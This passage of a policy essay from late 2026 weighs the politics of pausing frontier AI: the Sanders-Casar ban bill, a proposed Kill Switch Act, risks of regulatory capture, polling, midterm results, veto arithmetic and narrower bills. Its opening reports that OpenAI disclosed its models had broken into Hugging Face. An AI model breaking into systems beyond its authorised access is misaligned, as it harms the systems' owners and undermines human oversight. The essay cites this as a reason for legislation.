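Legislatures are also slow. A company can stop a training run within hours, whereas a bill has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days. Passing a bill takes longer than introducing one, however, so Congress has a good reason not to decide on each pause itself. It could instead grant an agency emergency powers in advance. The Kill Switch Act would also help by requiring developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

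Such an agency might do its job badly. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column that takes the dangers of AI seriously, cites the $9 billion the Postal Service lost in the 2025 financial year and asks how confident Americans should be that Washington could oversee something much harder. The column concedes that the comparison proves nothing about an AI regulator. Its greater concern is political, because a cabinet department answers to the president and could decide which companies' models may proceed. That risk should concern Sanders's supporters too, since their opponents will sometimes run the department.

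The government's record on AI chips is better evidence for the worry than the Postal Service is. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major customer of Nvidia. Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for smuggling for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure, and the department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026. The episode does not prove regulatory capture, but an agency policing a pause would face companies at least as rich and determined as those in this case.

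The last objection is that American voters would be deciding for everyone. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, which answers part of the objection. Some company heads also say they would support slowing down under such agreements. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and reports that Demis Hassabis would support a pause on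 similar terms.

People in Nigeria or Brazil have no vote on Anthropic's training runs and would have none on an American pause. Unlike the training runs, a pause law would at least have to get through public debate among 435 representatives and 100 senators. That is still a poor substitute for the consent of everyone at risk, but an American decision to continue development would also lack that consent.

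### What voters have said so far

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but much less about what they want done. AP's September poll found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but not how much delay they would accept. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll gave a better indication of what people want by offering a choice between different ways of developing superhuman AI, although support for a pause overlapped with support for other kinds of regulation.

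In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, while 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Anyone who cites distrust of one as a reason to put the other in charge has to account for the similar distrust of the other.

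Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. They conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI policy. That is reasonable, but the answer combines AI with data centres and does not show which policy voters wanted. Voters who feared for their jobs, feared extinction or wanted America to beat China could all have given the same answer.

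Voters also decided on roughly 45 local measures about data centres, according to Landes, who cites a count reported by Tom's Hardware. About 33 restrictive measures passed. Because these decisions were binding, they are stronger evidence of what people wanted than any poll, but the voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The measures give local governments some influence over where companies build and what they pay, but nobody asked voters whether frontier models are too dangerous to develop. A resident who votes against a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill may not object if the company trains the same model in the next state. Another resident might vote for the data centre because the town needs the tax revenue, and still want Congress to stop the training of more powerful models.

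A better test of public opinion would give people time and evidence before asking for their views. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, in a forum organised with Meta. They discussed how AI chatbots should advise and interact with people, but not whether companies should stop developing more powerful models. A similar forum on a pause could ask participants how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, both before and after they heard from each side. If their answers barely changed, it would be harder to dismiss ordinary polls as uninformed.

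### Congress in December 2026

The Sanders and Casar bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Landes reports that both versions are still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers. Democrats did win both, and according to Lau and colleagues they will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has since called for all three main parts of the bill: the pause, the new department and the ban.

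These majorities are too small to impose a pause over Trump's opposition. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, then 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. Democrats are also unlikely to be unanimous about a bill that would halt one of the country's fastest-growing industries.

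Democrats in Congress have not agreed on who there should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on the subject, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on such a committee.

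Narrower bills have better prospects because some Republicans already support them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write legislation and assess the causes of AI malfunctions. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Such intervention could stop a single dangerous model without pausing the whole field. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

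States may act before Congress. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A state cannot make a treaty with China, but it can set conditions for companies that operate within its borders, as the city of Cambridge did for Biogen. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to do this.
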